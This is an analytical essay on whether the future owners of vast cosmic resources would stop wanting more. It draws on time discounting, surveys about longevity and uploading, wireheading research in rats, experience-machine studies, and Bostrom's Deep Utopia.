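A person's desire for a longer life can saturate if they care less about later years than earlier ones. Suppose they value each year 1 per cent less than the one before. An endless life is then worth as much to them as 100 years at full value, and the first thousand years provide 99.996 per cent of that value. At a discount of 0.01 per cent a year, an endless life is worth 10,000 years at full value.

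Parfit's view gives people a reason to discount their distant future, because connections of memory and character weaken over time. Someone a million years from now might share almost nothing with the person who paid for their survival. But a mind running a million times faster would live through a million subjective years in one calendar year, before a discount based on calendar time had much effect.

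Discounting would also reduce the value of distant resources. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, note that it would take at least 60,000 years to reach the far end of the Milky Way and about two million to reach Andromeda, the nearest major galaxy. At a discount rate of 0.01 per cent a year, a benefit 100,000 years away is worth about one part in 22,000 of the same benefit now. An owner who discounted at that rate would have little selfish interest in most of the galaxy. But if patient people end up with most of the wealth, as Christiano expects, the people who control these resources may be those who discount least.

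Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics puts a finite limit on value of any kind. They calculate that 2 per cent growth for 100,000 years would make the world economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size. By comparison, they estimate that converting the entire mass of the Milky Way into people who each produce $1 million of value a year would, over the same period, return only about 0.08 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest now. In the long run, the amount of matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light.

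This limits how much anyone can have, but it doesn't mean their desires will saturate. A person with a linear desire for copies would run out of matter while still wanting more. Sandberg and Manheim think the usual economic assumption that more is always better must fail somewhere. They give the example of blueberries, which stop being good at some absurd volume, but the same may not be true of years of life.

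### What people say they want

Researchers have asked people how long they want to live much more often than how many copies they want. The answers vary widely with the question:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, about 2013 | What age would you like to reach? | 9% past 100, including 4% past 120 and 1% forever |
| British adults, 2018 | The same | 9% past 200, and a further 17% forever |
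| About 900 American adults, 2021 | Would you take a treatment that let you live forever? | 33% yes, 42% no, 25% unsure |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Would you choose immortality? | 45% yes, 41% no |
| American adults, 2025 | What age would you like to reach? | 91 on average |

The first two rows come from the Faraday Institute's *Science & Religion* (2022), the third from the Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021), and the last from Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Thinking About Aging* (2025).

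People who say they want to live only to a modest age may be thinking of frailty. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64 per cent of respondents would accept a shorter life if it were free of decline, and 61 per cent would stop their biological ageing at a chosen age if they could. People also have modest plans for extra time. Buder and Biró (2026, *Longevity*) surveyed 5,000 people in five countries in May 2026, and most said they would spend extra healthy years on leisure, travel, family and friends.

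These answers have little effect on how much of a galaxy people would use. If a third of the world's eight billion people wanted to live forever, each as a single digital mind running at human speed, they would together need about 110 gigawatts, roughly the output of a hundred large power stations.

Attitudes to uploading and copying matter more, but the evidence about them is thin. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 54 per cent said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28 per cent said the person would survive. In *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, Mou and Lan (2025) found that 462 young Chinese adults reacted more negatively to living forever physically than digitally. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people who believe in an afterlife are more likely to condemn uploading morally, but it measures approval,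 not how many people would want to be uploaded themselves.

People who have arranged to be frozen after death have thought more than most about longer lives and copies of themselves. In Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, about half said that a digital copy made by destroying their brain would be them in every way that matters, and 43 per cent said they cared as much about their uploaded self 200 years later as about themselves now. If they discounted the future by even 1 per cent a year, they would care only 13 per cent as much about that later self. The respondents chose to take part and belong to a small community, so their answers are weak evidence about people in general, though controllers might be more like them than like the public.

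Asking people who had already been uploaded might not settle whether a person survives uploading. A respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too. It would report having survived whether or not the original person had.

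The cryonics survey also asked people to imagine waking after 250 years to learn that a copy of their mind was doing menial work, such as running space probes. Among those who found this plausible, a third were very bothered. Frozen Futures notes that they might have been just as bothered if the copied mind were someone else's. None of these surveys asked how many copies of themselves people would pay for, or whether they would choose a thousandth copy of themselves over a stranger's only life.

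## Contentment by changing the mind

A controller who could copy their own mind could probably also edit it. They could then remove a desire instead of satisfying it, or produce the feeling of satisfaction directly. Either might take very few resources, so even someone who had once wanted every galaxy within reach could end up using very little for selfish ends.

The idea that people can be satisfied by wanting less is ancient. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BC, Epicurus divided desires into natural and groundless ones. He thought natural things are easy to get and only vain ones are hard. He wrote that bread and water give a hungry person the highest pleasure, and that once the hunger has gone, plain food pleases as much as an expensive meal.

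This follows from what Epicurus meant by pleasure: freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the soul. Nobody can have less than no pain, so the desire for pleasure saturates in the strict sense, and a few meals and some calm reflection are enough to satisfy it. He similarly thought that people who understand that death is nothing to them stop yearning for immortality and choose the most pleasant time over the longest. So an Epicurean controller would have little use for the ten billion years that a star could provide.

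Epicurus considered vain desires insatiable, according to the translation in Epicurus.info's *Happiness*. His remedy was to reason oneself out of them, which requires being willing to try.

People also lose desires without trying. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call desires that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". Elster contrasted the fox, whose change of mind happens without his noticing, with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do.

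Adapting as the fox did would hardly restrain a controller, because almost everything is available to someone who owns a galaxy. Their aspirations might even rise, as aspirations do with income. A controller would come to want less only by deliberately trying to.

### The rats and the lever

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, some rats that could get food for only one hour a day spent that hour pressing for the current, and starved. Many people concluded that the electrodes had reached the brain's "pleasure centres". Producing satisfaction by acting directly on the brain or mind is now called wireheading.

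The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later gave reasons to doubt that the rats were enjoying themselves. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste without watching how hard it works to get it. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating on their own but still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also made rats eat greedily by running current through electrodes, but the rats showed no more sign of liking the food.

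Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain, and that dopamine mostly drives wanting. A controller with an electrode like the rats' might crave each pulse and enjoy none of them. The craving would never saturate, although each pulse would use almost no energy. Contentment would require stimulating liking, which is harder than stimulating wanting. It looks possible, because rats lick their lips more, a sign of liking, when researchers inject opioid drugs into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the brain.

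### What the argument needs

The argument that wireheading would free a controller's resources has four premises:

1. How satisfied a person is depends on their state of mind.
2. Advanced technology could produce satisfied states of mind cheaply.
3. A rational, selfish controller would use that technology.
4. The resources the controller no longer needed would then be free for other purposes.

The word "satisfied" has two meanings here. A person is satisfied when they feel content, but a desire is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case. A collector who falsely believes she owns a billion galaxies may feel content, though her desire to own them is unsatisfied. So the opening premise holds only for the feeling, unless all the person wants is to feel a certain way.

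The resources needed for satisfaction depend on how much of it the controller wants. A single digital mind could run for ages on a tiny fraction of a star's output, and there is no obvious reason why a happy mind should need more power than a miserable one. Wireheading would therefore take almost no resources for a controller who wants only to be as happy as one human-sized mind can be.

An owner's desire for as much bliss as possible, by contrast, is linear. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, discusses "utilitronium", a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Each star converted into it would add as much bliss as the one before.

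Pearce observes that the prospect appeals to almost no one, and suggests that one reason is the loss of self. If someone's matter became utilitronium, the bliss would not seem to be theirs. A selfish owner who wants to remain the same person would therefore limit how far they went, just as they would limit how far they enlarged their mind, unless they thought of any blissful copy as themselves.

### The experience machine

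The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank while believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse, which would show that they care about more than how their lives feel. If he was right, a selfish controller might turn down a lifetime of perfect experiences.

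Several philosophers have tested this with surveys. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original version to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, instead asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to say whether they would leave.

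Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also tried a version in which life was equally happy inside and outside the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested whether people refused the machine because they would lose their friends and family.

| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
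| Stay in a machine or leave for a maximum-security prison | 24 students (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in a machine or leave to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Choose for a stranger who would be much happier in the machine | About 80 students (Weijers) | 55% |
| Choose for a stranger who would be equally happy either way | 81 people online (Rowland) | 10% |
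| Enter a machine with far more enjoyable experiences | 140 American adults (Weijers) | 42% |
| The same, after friends and family have entered their own machines | 101 American adults (Weijers) | 68% |

De Brigard took his results to show that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers tried to remove this bias and other distractions in steps. Rewriting the scenario to avoid irrelevant worries raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12 points, and supposing that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine raised it by 12 more.

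Rowland's result suggests that reality still matters to people when pleasure doesn't favor either life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland gave people no way to say the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality said the choice made no difference.

The philosophers wanted to know whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. To forecast what controllers would do, we need to know from the same surveys whether people would enter the machine, whatever their reasons. Status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument about value, but it would also affect a real controller's decision. Someone who stays out of the machine from habit keeps their other desires, just as someone who stays out on principle does.

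Controllers also have less to gain from an experience machine than most people. Half of De Brigard's students said they would leave one for life as a millionaire in Monaco, and the owner of a galaxy could have a far better life than that. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter a machine. If technology could produce any pleasure inside a machine, it could presumably produce the same pleasure outside one. The choice would then resemble the one in Rowland's study, where nine people in ten preferred reality.

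### Bliss that leaves the desires alone

A controller might take a drug. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an "experience pill" in *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they stay in touch with the world and the people in it.

Pearce favours something similar, permanently raising the mood a person tends to return to. He argues that even a radical rise would preserve most of a person's values, memories and existing preferences, which makes it more attractive than utilitronium.

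But people whose preferences stay the same will keep spending as before. A collector in a permanently wonderful mood might still want the next galaxy and enjoy acquiring it more than ever. To free her resources, the treatment would have to change what she wants, which may be the part of herself she most wants to protect.

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper, describes a hypothetical small operation that makes a person want everything that actually happens. All their desires are then satisfied, but they lose any reason to act and sink into lethargy. The paper considers whether someone should judge such a change by the desires they have now or by the ones they would have afterwards.

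Almost any change to a person's desires looks bad when judged by the desires they have now. Suppose that nine-tenths of what an owner cares about is the existence of a monument made of a thousand stars, and one-tenth is how they feel. Building the monument could give them everything they care about. The operation to change their desires would leave them perfectly content without a monument, but by their present standards that is worth only a tenth as much. They would refuse the operation, even though they would be glad afterwards if they had agreed to it.

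This rule seems too strict as advice, because it implies that children should never give up wanting to be astronauts. Judging by later desires has the opposite fault. It favours the desires that are easiest to satisfy, and the easiest is wanting things to be as they already are. The paper concludes that satisfying a desire does a person more good when its object is worth wanting. But present desires matter most for a forecast, because a controller chooses using the desires it has now.

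Bostrom suggests a way round this in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, where he says that people who look down on engineered pleasure might easily change their minds if they tried it. They may well do so, but Berridge's rats show why that would be weak evidence that they liked it. Someone who refuses to stop a treatment may want it without liking it. A controller who knew this might avoid the first dose, as many people avoid heroin.

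People have more reason to remove desires they already wish they did not have, and envy is a good candidate. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay about how large future populations will be, predicts that digital minds will choose not to mind when a neighbour has a fancier car. If one of two rivals for prestige stopped caring about it, they would display almost none of the 500,000 stars that their contest would otherwise use up.

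An owner could give up envy without losing anything they still wanted. Fear is harder to give up, because an armed neighbour would still be a danger to an owner who no longer felt afraid.

### What the contented would do with a galaxy

A controller who became content would no longer have a selfish use for some of their resources, but someone would still have to decide to use those resources for something else.

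The patient in *The Desire Machine* would never make that decision, because they would approve of the galaxy as it was. They would approve just as much if a neighbour seized it. A wireheaded controller who wanted the bliss to last might instead keep every star as fuel or defence. Wireheading removes the need for comforts, but not necessarily the desire for more years or for safety, which can be close to linear in resources.

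The treatment might also remove the controller's concern for others. The argument about diminishing returns depends on a weak impartial desire being enough to direct spending once selfish desires fade. If both kinds of desire disappear together, the controller will no longer want to spend the galaxy's resources on strangers. A controller could avoid this by giving the resources away first, leaving instructions with obedient machines, or editing only their selfish desires. But they would have to care about strangers enough to plan for them before the change.

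Contented people may also prefer that nobody uses the resources. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* raises the concern that people alive when humanity settles space will keep the population small to protect their own quality of life. It compares them to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who block new housing because they like their neighbourhood as it is.

A reader replied that material self-interest would not require this, since the Milky Way alone could give every living person a solar system. Objecting to people living in the other reachable galaxies would be closer to an aesthetic preference, perhaps for a clean and untouched universe. That preference would be impartial if someone valued an empty universe for its own sake and self-interested if they wanted an empty view, but either motive could keep the same galaxies empty.

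### Choosing simple tastes

People could also choose modest tastes without any drastic operation. The essay on cosmic NIMBYs predicts that digital minds, which could edit themselves, would avoid tastes that are hard to satisfy. They might prefer to do abstract mathematics and write poetry with friends, which would take very little energy or matter.

This is more plausible for new desires than for existing ones. A person who lived for a million years would probably replace most of their interests many times, and each time they could choose an easily satisfied one without betraying anything they cared about. *The Desire Machine* describes a similar case, in which someone could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Woodworking seems the better choice because the person is more likely to succeed at it.

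This reason for choosing modest tastes is much weaker for a controller. Someone who owns a galaxy could easily go to Mars or build a monument out of a thousand stars, and would be frustrated only by desires that a galaxy could not satisfy. A purely selfish controller who could satisfy an extravagant taste as reliably as a modest one would have no reason to prefer the modest one, but a controller who cared about others would, because it would leave more for them.

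Controllers might instead change the tastes of the people under them. The same essay warns that an authoritarian regime could force its digital subjects to want the regime to continue. Subjects who needed little and asked for nothing would leave more for the ruler, who could keep expensive tastes.

Competition could also work against modest tastes. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that even minds with no interest in reproducing would have to compete for resources with lines of minds that kept copying themselves. A population that had chosen to be content with poetry could lose most of its stars to one that had not, unless it kept enough of them for defence.

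### If every want could be engineered

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if technology could give them almost anything, including control over their own emotions and desires. He calls such a world "plastic". In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that human effort would be redundant there even for self-improvement. Machines could train people's bodies while they slept and edit new skills into their brains.

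Bostrom thinks engineered pleasure alone would be worth more than most people suppose, but he adds other things people might want. They could attach the pleasure to beauty, truth or goodness. They could set themselves arbitrary goals and forbid shortcuts, as golfers do when they use a club to get the ball into the hole. They could care whether a friend did something in person, or keep up a tradition that would lapse if robots performed it.

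Most of these wants take hardly any resources to satisfy, because their value depends on who does something and how. Having the resources of a second star would not improve a game of golf. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's example of a person who, on their 200th birthday, enjoys their 162,330th cup of tea as much as one a century earlier. Boiling the water for three cups a day for a billion years would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a billionth of a second.

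New experiences might run out over a very long life, since there may be only so much great art to appreciate. Bostrom answers that people could adjust what they find interesting and learn to notice finer differences. This would also weaken the case for endless spending on new goods, because a controller could renew their interest in old ones.

Bostrom says in the interview that some people have unlimited appetites, and gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underplays this problem, because people would compete for rank and for control over others however advanced their technology became.

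The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that Bostrom's book describes what people like its author would want, with little about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Such desires could use up a galaxy's resources, and the power to edit one's own mind would not necessarily weaken them. A conqueror who judged by present desires would see the loss of ambition as a defeat, and might use the technology to keep it from fading.
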